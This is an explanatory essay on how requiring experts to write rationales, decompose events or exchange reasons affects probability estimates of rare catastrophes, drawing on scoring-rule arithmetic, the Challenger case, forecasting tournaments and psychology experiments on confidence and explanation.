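# Does requiring written rationales change expert probability estimates of rare catastrophes?

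## What would it mean for a rationale to improve an estimate of a rare catastrophe?

Governments, insurers and safety engineers sometimes need a probability for a disaster that has seldom or never happened, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. The historical record is too thin to supply one, so they ask experts, using a planned procedure that researchers call an elicitation. Many elicitations also require a rationale, a written statement of the reasons behind the estimate, in the hope that experts who must give reasons will think harder. Whether this requirement changes the estimates, and whether it improves them, are empirical questions. Both are hard to answer for rare catastrophes, which are very harmful events with few or no precedents, usually assigned a probability of a few percent or much less by experts. The difficulty is that the obvious way to test an estimate is to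 wait and see whether the event happens.

Suppose a space agency asks a safety engineer for the chance of losing its crewed vehicle on any one flight, and the engineer writes "1 in 100." The agency then asks for the estimate again, with reasons. This time the engineer starts from the record of solid-fuel rockets, which failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Some of those were new designs with faults that engineers later fixed, so mature rockets fail perhaps 1 time in 50. Careful inspection and choice of parts might bring that below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. But the vehicle has two such rockets, which doubles the rate per flight, so the engineer may want to revise the first estimate.

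The figures come from *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 Challenger accident. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

### Three demands and three effects

"Give your reasons" can mean several things. Experts may have to write down their own reasons alone, as the engineer did. They may have to split the event into causes, routes or successive steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates, which researchers call decomposition. Or they may have to exchange reasons with other experts, either anonymously on paper, as in the Delphi method, or in open argument.

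These demands could change an estimate in different ways. Writing alone brings in no outside information, so any change has to come from the expert remembering more or weighing what they know differently. Decomposition changes the questions the expert answers, and combining the answers can change the estimate even if nobody has learned anything. Exchange brings in other people's facts, and also their social pressure. Studies often combine these demands. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of top accuracy in earlier tournaments) to explain their probabilities and argue about them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's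 forecasts. Because participants both wrote and argued, that result does not show what effect the writing had by itself.

Requiring a written rationale may change an expert's estimate, bring a group's estimates closer together, or make the estimates more accurate. Any of these effects can occur without the others.

Percentage points are a poor measure of change when probabilities are small. A change from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, yet it multiplies the expected deaths by ten. Researchers therefore often use odds, p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm, the log-odds. In log-odds, 0.1% is −6.91 and 1% is −4.60. The difference of 2.31 is the same as that between 50% and 91%.

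Agreement is much easier to measure than accuracy, but it does not show that an estimate is accurate. If NASA's managers had persuaded the engineers, everyone would have agreed on 1 in 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the first 38 of the XPT's 172 questions to resolve. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the two groups' average probabilities for the actual outcomes were 9.7% and 24.6%. Even if the superforecasters had fully adopted the experts' view, the combined group would still have thought these outcomes unlikely. Four related questions are a small sample, but they show that opposing camps can err in the same direction.

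Disagreement among experts may be useful. According to *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, when experts give probability distributions, larger and more diverse panels have better statistical accuracy. A procedure that brings experts' estimates closer by making them think alike could lose that benefit.

### How forecasters keep score

An expert is calibrated if events happen about as often as the expert's probabilities imply, so about one in a hundred of the events put at 1% should occur. A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. In a simulation by Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, one forecaster ignored all current information and always issued the long-run distribution. That forecaster was calibrated but had a mean squared error of 0.99, compared with 0.67 for a forecaster who used the available information.

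Scoring rules reward both calibration and information. For an event with forecast probability p, the Brier score is (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect score is zero and all others are negative. Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper because, if the true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected score worse than the best possible by (p − q)², which is zero only when p equals q.

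The same formula can, on average, score a forecast of zero better than one that recognises the event is possible. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true probability of 10%, where a forecast of 0 has an excess penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 25% has one of 0.0225. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) state in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that for any event less likely than not, a forecast of zero scores better than every forecast above twice the true probability. If the true probability of a catastrophe is 0.1%, an expert who says 0.3% will therefore score worse on average than one who says zero.

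The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for an event that then happens. Partly for that reason, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended logarithmic scoring rules for tournaments on human extinction.

### Why rare events defeat the scores

Changing the rule does not produce more data. Here are two forecasters of the same catastrophe, one at 1% and the other at 0.1%.

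| Score and outcome | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, no catastrophe | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | about 0.0001 |
| Brier, catastrophe | 0.9801 | 0.9980 | 0.0179 |
| Logarithmic, no catastrophe | −0.0101 | −0.0010 | 0.0090 |
| Logarithmic, catastrophe | −4.61 | −6.91 | 2.30 |

Nearly always, the catastrophe does not come and the two forecasters finish a ten-thousandth of a Brier point apart.

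To calculate how many trials it would take to tell the 1% and 0.1% forecasts apart, suppose an observer starts out indifferent between them and wants odds of 20 to 1 before choosing. Each independent trial multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome under one forecast divided by its probability under the other. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the observer needs a total of ln 20, or 2.996, in favour of one forecast. Each trial adds the difference between the two forecasts' logarithmic scores, and Serafini and colleagues give the expected value of this difference. A trial without the event adds ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905 in favour of 0.1%, while a trial with the event adds ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 in favour of 1%.

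If 0.1% is true, the average gain per trial for that forecast is

0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.00674,

and 2.996 / 0.00674 comes to about 445 trials. If 1% is true, the average gain for that forecast is

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.01407,

and 2.996 / 0.01407 comes to about 213 trials. These are the points at which the expected evidence reaches the bar, and luck matters a good deal in any single run. One unlucky event under the 0.1% forecast wipes out the evidence of some 254 quiet trials.

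An observer needs centuries of independent years to tell whether a rationale improved an estimate of a rare annual risk. For the risk of extinction by 2100, there is only one trial, and no one would survive to record an extinction. Asking 500 experts instead of five does not help, because they are all forecasting the same outcome.

Smaller gaps between forecasts are much harder to detect. Serafini and colleagues compared earthquake forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% across 10,000 places and periods, using confidence intervals to decide whether the data favoured either. When the true probability was 0.1%, the result was inconclusive 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% of the time with the logarithmic score. The 0.1% figure is realistic, since it is close to the estimated chance of a large shock near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 earthquake.

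Worse forecasters can also get better scores when the sample is small. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows in simulations that even perfect predictions sometimes score worse than predicting the observed frequency every time.

Judging forecasters only by whether they warned of disasters that happened favors those who always predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues showed this with a simulation that included an "extremist" whose forecasts were always far too high. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the well-informed forecaster. On the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12. A study would make the same mistake if it credited rationales with improving estimates because they had raised them before a catastrophe.

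### What researchers use in place of outcomes

One substitute is a set of similar questions whose outcomes are known. The 2,900 rocket flights served this purpose for the Shuttle. The method assumes that the past cases and the new one share the causes that matter. NASA officials denied this, arguing that the earlier rockets were unmanned and a crewed vehicle had to be safer. Feynman replied that the same officials appealed to history when they cited the high success rate of crewed flight. He added that a true risk of 1 in 100,000 would produce only a long string of perfect flights, but NASA had seen the troubles and near failures expected from a larger risk. Near failures are about the best evidence of this sort available for a rare catastrophe, though somebody has to judge how close each one came to failure.

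Coherence checks test whether an expert's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so they don't require knowing outcomes. An expert who gives 2% for a catastrophe this decade and 1% for the same catastrophe this century is incoherent, because the century includes the decade. Replacing both numbers with 1.5% would improve the total Brier score whether the catastrophe comes this decade, later in the century or never. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) traces the study of such dominated forecasts to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. But very different estimates can be coherent, such as 0.1% for the decade and 1% for the century, or 10% and 50%. Using coherence to measure accuracy therefore requires assuming that experts whose probabilities are coherent also give accurate ones.

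Tests on AI forecasters give that assumption mixed support. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that scores on some checks, notably those on conditional probabilities, correlated above 0.9 with accuracy across models. But a forecaster they built to correct its own inconsistencies was no more accurate, and the models they tested are now old. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had a second model read the reasoning behind a cluster of related forecasts and reconcile them, which improved Brier scores by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning the gain fell to 2.7%, and another method that removed every inconsistency reduced accuracy. So the reasoning contained information that the probabilities alone did not, at least for AI systems on ordinary questions that resolved within months. The experiment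 tested the effect of reading rationales, not whether writing them improved the original forecasts.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts is a third stand-in. An expert who does well on questions that resolve in two years may deserve more trust about 2100, provided that skill carries over to remote and unfamiliar questions. In the XPT data, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. The track records therefore give no reason to trust the worried experts over the unworried, or the reverse. Skill may still carry over, since nobody yet knows which long-run estimates were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggested a refinement, using clusters of early warning signs that experts choose for their link to the long-run outcome, but that link would have to be taken on trust.

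### Reciprocal scoring

The remaining substitute is to score people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Scores are ready as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question concerns the next century.

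Why would anyone aim at the truth under such rules? In the paper's model each forecaster receives a noisy signal of the true value θ and cares about two distances: from the truth, with weight α, and from the average of the other forecasts, with weight π, which represents the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average:

f = [α × (best guess of θ) + π × (best guess of the others' average)] / (α + π)

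If everyone's signal is unbiased and independent, a forecaster's best guess of the others' average is their own signal. Both terms then reward the same number, and a bigger prize encourages more effort to find it.

The problem is meeting that condition. In the same paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next hundred years and win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The low-effort equilibria disappear if at least one forecaster always works hard, the others know it, the prize is large enough and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. That last expectation is doubtful for rare catastrophes, as the persistent disagreement between camps in the XPT suggests.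 And if all the forecasters' signals are biased in the same direction, their answers match, they all win the prize and the shared error goes unnoticed.

When forecasters are scored on how closely they match another team's forecast, a forecaster who finds a new argument has a reason to leave it out of their estimate if the other team is unlikely to think of it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This is more reassuring for a fact in an obscure article than for an argument that only one specialist is equipped to make.

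Their experiment used ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all due to resolve within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to a prize for accuracy, a prize for reciprocal scoring or a prize by lottery. On a standardised error scale, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy prize, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a second measure, which scored the whole spread of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the accuracy prize. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review that classes the method as a form of output agreement between groups, notes that the reciprocal-scoring participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters, not one another's. People who tried to guess what good forecasters would say about questions such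 as next month's oil price therefore did about as well as people who tried to guess the outcome. The experiment could not test whether good forecasters are worth matching on extinction.

### What else a rationale is for

A rationale can be useful even if it doesn't make the estimate more accurate, because it lets readers check the reasoning. Before the Challenger flight, officials knew that hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so they wrote of "a safety factor of three". Feynman pointed out that nobody had designed the seals to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong and that nobody understood it. Readers who had only the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 could have doubted it, but they could not have found that mistake.

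Reasons also help people use a number. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock observe that probabilities alone persuade few policymakers, who want to know what the figures mean. Feynman, for example, explained that if the chance of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

Finally, a rationale can show that an expert answered a different question from the one asked. Suppose one engineer gives a probability of 1 in 100 that a single booster will fail, and another gives 1 in 50 that either of a flight's two boosters will fail. The engineers agree about the risk, but someone who collected only their numbers would record a twofold disagreement about the vehicle's safety and might average the two estimates.

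## Does writing down one's own reasons move the number?

Psychologists have mostly studied the effect of writing down one's own reasons in students, who answered quiz questions, judged fictional firefighters or guessed how poisonous an imaginary insect was. A general request to justify an answer barely changed people's numbers. Asking for reasons for a particular outcome changed them more, in a direction that depended on the outcome.

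### Reasons for and against one's own answer

People are often surer of their answers than they should be. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, cite earlier experiments in which people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain. They suspected that people lean towards an answer early and then notice mainly the evidence for it. If so, making people write down the evidence against their answer should reduce their overconfidence.

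In their first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered ten general-knowledge questions with two options each, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For another ten questions, they first had to write down every reason they could find for and against each option and rate each reason's strength.

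The second experiment separated supporting reasons from opposing ones. Another 200 volunteers answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For 30 more, they chose an answer and wrote down reasons before giving a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting their choice, another wrote the best reason against it, and the rest wrote one of each.

The table gives each figure without written reasons and then with them. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the share of correct answers. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share correct at each probability level, so lower is better.

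| Reasons requested | Average stated probability | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, for and against both options | 72.0% → 69.7% | 62.9% → 66.9% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting the choice | 72.2% → 71.6% | 62.4% → 62.2% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against the choice | 71.3% → 70.4% | 63.8% → 65.3% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
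| One of each | 71.2% → 70.3% | 64.5% → 64.6% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing supporting reasons made no difference. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people think of these reasons without prompting. The result also counts against the idea that writing helps just by making people work harder, since then supporting reasons should have helped too.

The full list of reasons cut overconfidence by 6.3 points, but only 2.3 points came from lower probabilities. The other 4.0 came from more correct answers, an increase that was not statistically significant on its own. Listing reasons before choosing may therefore have improved some of the choices as well as people's confidence in them.

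The evidence that writing contrary reasons improves calibration is weaker than later summaries of Koriat and colleagues' paper suggest. Writing one contrary reason improved the calibration score by 0.006, which was statistically significant. Writing one reason of each kind improved it by the same amount, but that result was not significant. Koriat and colleagues compared each group with its own earlier answers, not with the other groups, so the experiment gives little basis for saying that a contrary reason helps alone but not alongside a supporting one. They did notice that people who wrote both often gave a contrary reason that merely qualified the supporting one. Another 44 volunteers, who wrote a reason for each option before choosing, showed no improvement.

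People also found it hard to write contrary reasons. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in the contrary group for writing mostly supporting reasons, although the result was still significant with them included.

The strength of the contrary reasons did not seem to affect people's confidence. In the first experiment, confidence correlated at 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer, but at 0.00 with the total strength of the reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, while people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. An expert might likewise raise an estimate after describing how a catastrophe could happen, however weak or strong the description was.

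An expert who gives a pandemic a 0.1% chance has in effect chosen "no pandemic" with 99.9% confidence, so the supporting reasons are reasons to expect no pandemic, and the contrary reasons are ways one could happen. But after the volunteers listed all their reasons, their overconfidence was mostly in answers they gave a probability of 90% or more. Experts' confidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen is always in that range, so the method may work least well where they would need it most.

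Other researchers have found that thinking about the other side helps with different biases. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments with 150 participants. They tested the technique on the tendency to read new evidence on social issues as favouring one's existing view, and on the tendency to look for evidence that confirms a first impression of someone's personality. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) count this study among several demonstrations that considering the opposite reduces bias, and credit Hoch (1985) with using the technique to reduce overconfidence. They add that Lord and colleagues gave evidence that participants were not just telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear.

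Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts, too, were less swayed by an anchor (a number seen just before making an estimate) after listing arguments against it. Anchors also affect estimates of catastrophes. In the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous describes surveying more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987 about the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He first asked some of them whether the chance was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. Compared with people who saw no number, the first group gave lower estimates and the second gave higher ones, regardless of how familiar they were with nuclear issues or how concerned they were about war.

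The same chapter gives a reason to be careful with rationales. Northcraft and Neale had estate agents tour a house in Tucson and gave them information packets that differed only in the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, while those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. When asked for their three main considerations, only about one agent in ten mentioned the listing price. Agents who tried to write full and honest rationales would mostly have left out the listing price, even though it had moved their estimates by thousands of dollars.

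### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Asking for reasons can also bias estimates. Hirt and Markman trace the first demonstration to Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz in 1977. Participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained in writing why a patient might later have taken some action, such as committing suicide or giving to the Peace Corps. Those who had explained an event thought it more likely to happen, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

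Writing may not be necessary for this effect. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, though they did not predict a better record. In both experiments, students who also explained the event gave the same predictions as those who only imagined it. Carroll concluded that events seem more likely when they are easier to picture.

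Koehler (1991) reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and proposed a different mechanism. To explain how something could happen, people temporarily assume that it does, then check how well the evidence fits. In doing so, they look for supporting evidence, read ambiguous evidence as support and neglect alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will make them more confident in it.

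This seems to conflict with Koriat and colleagues' finding that writing a supporting reason did not raise confidence. The results probably differ because of who picked the outcome. Koriat's volunteers gave reasons for an answer they had just chosen, so they had probably thought of those reasons already. Ross and Carroll assigned the outcome, so many participants had to consider a possibility they would otherwise have passed over. Experts who explain their own estimates are in the position of Koriat's volunteers, while those who have to write about how humanity might die out are closer to Ross's participants.

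Hirt and Markman's experiment shows how large the effect can be and how to remove it. They gave students the records of two firefighters, one successful and one not. Each record showed two risky and two cautious answers from a test of willingness to take risks, so the records gave no evidence that risk-taking helped or hurt. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might not matter. Others explained two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group did arithmetic. All the students then estimated the true correlation between risk-taking and success, from −1 to 1. Hirt and Markman analysed the answers of 307 students.

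The control group's average estimate was 0.32. Students who had explained only why risk-takers do better gave an average of 0.65, and those who had explained only why risk-takers do worse gave an average of −0.17. Every group that explained two possibilities averaged between 0.26 and 0.33, regardless of which two or their order. A second explanation therefore kept the average close to the control group's even when it was not the opposite of the first.

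Students who gave two explanations ended up where the control group already was, so the second explanation only undid the harm done by the first. In their written comments, students in the control group mentioned an average of 1.55 possible relationships, compared with 1.58 for those who gave two explanations and 1.29 for those who gave one. This suggests that the control group was already considering alternatives, and that having to explain a single outcome made students consider fewer. Asking for reasons on both sides may be necessary mainly to avoid the harm of asking for reasons on only one.

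In a later experiment, Hirt and Markman found that how well the remedy worked depended on how plausible people found the alternative they had to explain. So an expert who finds every route to human extinction far-fetched may write one down and still give the same estimate.

The closest evidence on small probabilities comes from two experiments with mock jurors. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes murder scenarios in which the defendant said a DNA match was a coincidence. Jurors took this explanation more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. The result suggests that vivid examples can affect how people treat even very small probabilities, although the jurors were weighing a defence rather than forecasting a disaster.

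### When reasons are hard to find

Asking people for too many contrary reasons can increase bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it had been likely all along. They asked people to list either two or ten ways the event could have turned out differently. People who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, while those who listed ten showed more than usual. Listing ten was difficult, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives.

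The difficulty of making the list seems to matter more than its content. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports the same backfire when people listed many alternatives, and when they thought about alternatives while furrowing their brows, as people do when concentrating hard. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed either 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, but the results tended in the opposite direction when people put the difficulty down to their own lack of knowledge.

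Koriat and colleagues' first experiment may have avoided this problem by accident. They asked volunteers for all possible reasons but set no minimum, and the volunteers wrote an average of only 3.17 per question, counting reasons for and against both options.

These experiments concern events that had already happened, but the difficulty of listing reasons has a similar effect on predictions. Listing 12 ways to fail at something in the future is hard, and it affects people's expectations much as listing 3 ways to succeed does. This could be a particular problem for rare catastrophes, because someone who thinks a disaster nearly impossible will struggle to list ten ways it could happen and may take that difficulty as evidence of safety. Specialists may be especially prone to this, since they have less reason than students to blame the difficulty on their own ignorance.

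### Having to justify a judgment to someone else

Experts usually write rationales for a reader, which adds social pressure. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify oneself. People may expect to be judged on whether they turned out right (outcome accountability) or on how they reached their answers (process accountability). A required rationale is a mild form of process accountability.

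The standard review of this subject, by Lerner and Tetlock in 1999, was fairly favourable to process accountability, which means judging people on their reasoning rather than on outcomes. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, cite it for the view that process accountability can improve performance on a range of tasks, while judging people on outcomes tends to have bad side effects. They expected process accountability to help when people have to weigh several pieces of information by a rule, and perhaps to hurt when people do better by remembering similar cases. DeCaro and colleagues (2011) had found that videotaping people made them worse at learning categories that do not follow a simple rule, apparently because they abandoned intuition for trying out rules.

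Hoffmann and colleagues built one task of each type. In the first, 144 people learned to estimate how toxic a bug was, on a scale from 0 to 50, from a picture showing its leg length, antennae, wings and spots. With each feature scored from 0 to 5, the true toxicity was

y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5.

Because the features multiply one another, people do better by remembering similar bugs than by adding up features. In the second task, with 110 new participants, the formula was simply

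y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄,

which suits adding up.

Each person made 250 practice judgments, each time estimating a bug's toxicity, saying how far off they thought they were, and then seeing the right answer. On 20 trials, two at random in each block of 25, people in the justification group also had to explain their estimate well enough for someone else to reproduce it. They could not know in advance which trials these would be, so they had reason to think about their method every time. The closer another person came to their estimate using only the explanation, the better their chance of winning a €50 voucher. In the first experiment, an additional group stated how much each feature had contributed to the estimate on its 20 trials. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs four times each, without explanations or feedback.

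Justification did not make people more accurate in either task. On the new bugs in the first task, the average error was 6.2 points for the justification group, 5.7 for the group that broke estimates into parts and 5.5 for the control group. In the second task it was 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without. Hoffmann and colleagues compared hypotheses using Bayes factors. In the first task, the data were about 5.6 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. In the second, the data were about 11 times as likely if justification did not improve accuracy as if it did.

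Justifying their estimates did not change people's method either. Hoffmann and colleagues inferred from each person's estimates whether that person was adding up features or remembering similar bugs, and the proportions were much the same with and without justification. The quality of people's explanations was at most weakly correlated with their success at the end of practice (−0.03 in the first task and 0.16 in the second).

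People were less confident on trials with a justification. They thought their estimates were further off than usual, by 0.21 standard deviations in the first task and 0.27 in the second. On the trials just before and after, their confidence was close to average. The group that broke its estimates into parts did not become less confident on those trials. Hoffmann and colleagues had not predicted any of this, so it needs replicating, but it appeared in both experiments.

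Rationales could still help experts despite these results. Participants gave each estimate before they justified it, so the explanation could affect only their confidence and their later estimates. They also saw the right answer after every practice judgment, which probably taught them far more than their own explanations could. Experts on rare catastrophes get no such feedback and have more to gain from careful thought.

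Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier results were more favourable because most earlier studies compared process accountability with outcome accountability. Their own study compared it with no accountability. In three experiments, de Langhe and colleagues (2011) found that people who had to justify their reasoning did better on a task like the second one than people who had to justify their results. If having to justify results makes people perform worse, the group that justified its reasoning would do better even if doing so had no effect. For rare catastrophes, the comparison with no accountability is more useful because nobody can hold an expert accountable for an outcome decades away.

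Ashton (1990, 1992), however, found that giving reasons improved accuracy even without social pressure, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that process accountability improved calibration in one experiment and the ability to tell cases apart in another. But it did not improve accuracy in general, and it led people to use more irrelevant information. Most of this research took place in short laboratory sessions, whereas Chang and colleagues' accountability experiment with forecasters lasted a year.

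### What lower confidence would do to a small probability

The most consistent effect across these experiments is that people become slightly less confident when they look for contrary reasons or have just justified an estimate. None of the experiments used rare catastrophes, so we can only infer how estimates of them would change.

On a quiz question with two options, less confidence means a probability closer to 50%. If experts responded in the same way, and writing reasons moved their log-odds 10% closer to zero, an estimate of 0.1% would become about 0.2%.

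| Estimate before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Estimate after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.76 | 32% | 1.06 |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.14 | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −6.22 | 0.2% | 2.0 |
| 0.001% | −11.51 | −10.36 | 0.003% | 3.2 |

A loss of confidence that shrinks the log-odds by 10% hardly changes an estimate of 30% but doubles one of 0.1%. For small probabilities, it multiplies the estimate by about (1/p)^0.1, which grows as p gets smaller. The Shuttle engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 would become about 1 in 64, and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 would become about 1 in 32,000. The gap between them would shrink from a factor of 1,000 to about 500 without either group learning anything new.

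A 10% shrinkage in log-odds is in line with the quiz experiments. When Koriat and colleagues' volunteers listed all their reasons, their average probability fell from 72.0% to 69.7%. If we treat those averages as one person's estimates, the log-odds shrank by 12%. When volunteers gave one contrary reason, the same calculation gives 5%. For an estimate of 0.1%, a 12% shrinkage would raise the probability to about 0.23%, and a 5% shrinkage would raise it to about 0.14%.

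There are reasons to doubt that real experts would shrink their log-odds by a fixed percentage. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers said 100% less often and 50% more often, but used the values in between about as much as before. If a hundred experts all said 0.1% and one then switched to 50%, the panel's average would rise to about 0.6% while its median stayed at 0.1%. Shrinking by a percentage also can't change an estimate of zero, because its log-odds are negative infinity.

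The bigger doubt is that less confident experts may not move towards 50% at all. Someone with no knowledge should say 50% on a quiz question with two options, but an expert who is unsure about a catastrophe might fall back on how often such events have happened. If the historical rate is 0.01% and the expert moves 10% of the way towards it in log-odds, an estimate of 0.1% falls to 0.08%.

Experts could also become less sure without changing their central estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues' participants did something similar when they kept their answers but reported a larger expected error. But a wider range can still raise an expert's probability if that probability is an average over several possible risks. Suppose an expert's central estimate is 0.1%, and they think the true risk is equally likely to be half that (0.05%) or double it (0.2%). The average is 0.125%. If they become less sure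 and widen the range to a quarter (0.025%) or four times (0.4%), the average rises to 0.21%.

### How the wording of the request should matter

Suppose an expert puts the chance of a pandemic killing a tenth of humanity this decade at 0.1%, and a researcher asks them to "explain your estimate." The expert will probably write down the reasons they already had for thinking such a pandemic unlikely, so their estimate should barely change. Asking directly why the pandemic will not happen should have much the same result. The explanation effect would push the estimate down, but the expert is already almost sure there won't be one, so the estimate has little room to fall.

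Asking this expert to describe how the pandemic could happen should raise the estimate, because the expert has to give contrary reasons and also imagine and explain an outcome. Researchers who study contrary reasons treat the resulting change as a correction, while those who study the explanation effect treat it as a bias. Koriat and colleagues could call the change an improvement because they knew the answers to their questions. Hirt and Markman could call it a bias because their records contained no evidence either way. A researcher who sees an estimate of a pandemic rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doesn't know the correct probability and can't assume that the evidence is neutral.

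Asking an expert for reasons on both sides should leave the estimate close to what it would have been without written reasons, and perhaps slightly higher if the expert searches thoroughly for contrary reasons. The effect of asking for ten separate ways the pandemic could happen is harder to predict. The effort of listing them might convince the expert that there are few, which would lower the estimate, but listing them also breaks the event into parts, which may affect the estimate for other reasons.

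The same request can affect experts differently depending on their initial estimates. If an expert already thinks a pandemic is more likely than not, describing how it could happen should change the estimate little, because it supports what the expert already believes. Describing what would prevent it should lower the estimate. So if a researcher asks a whole panel to describe how the pandemic could happen, the low estimates should rise and the high ones should barely change. The panel's estimates would move closer together because of how the researcher worded the question.

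## Does splitting a catastrophe into steps raise or lower its probability?

Splitting a catastrophe into separate routes, any of which would be enough to cause it, tends to raise an expert's estimate, while splitting it into steps that must all happen tends to lower it. The expert adds the probabilities of the routes in the first case and multiplies the probabilities of the steps in the second. If the expert's probabilities were perfectly coherent, neither method would change the total.

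### Adding up routes

The main theory of how such lists affect people comes from the psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

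P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Splitting a description into explicit parts, which they call unpacking, can bring more evidence to mind. If A covers two routes, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The judged probability should therefore rise when someone unpacks the event and fall when someone unpacks the alternative. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both predictions.

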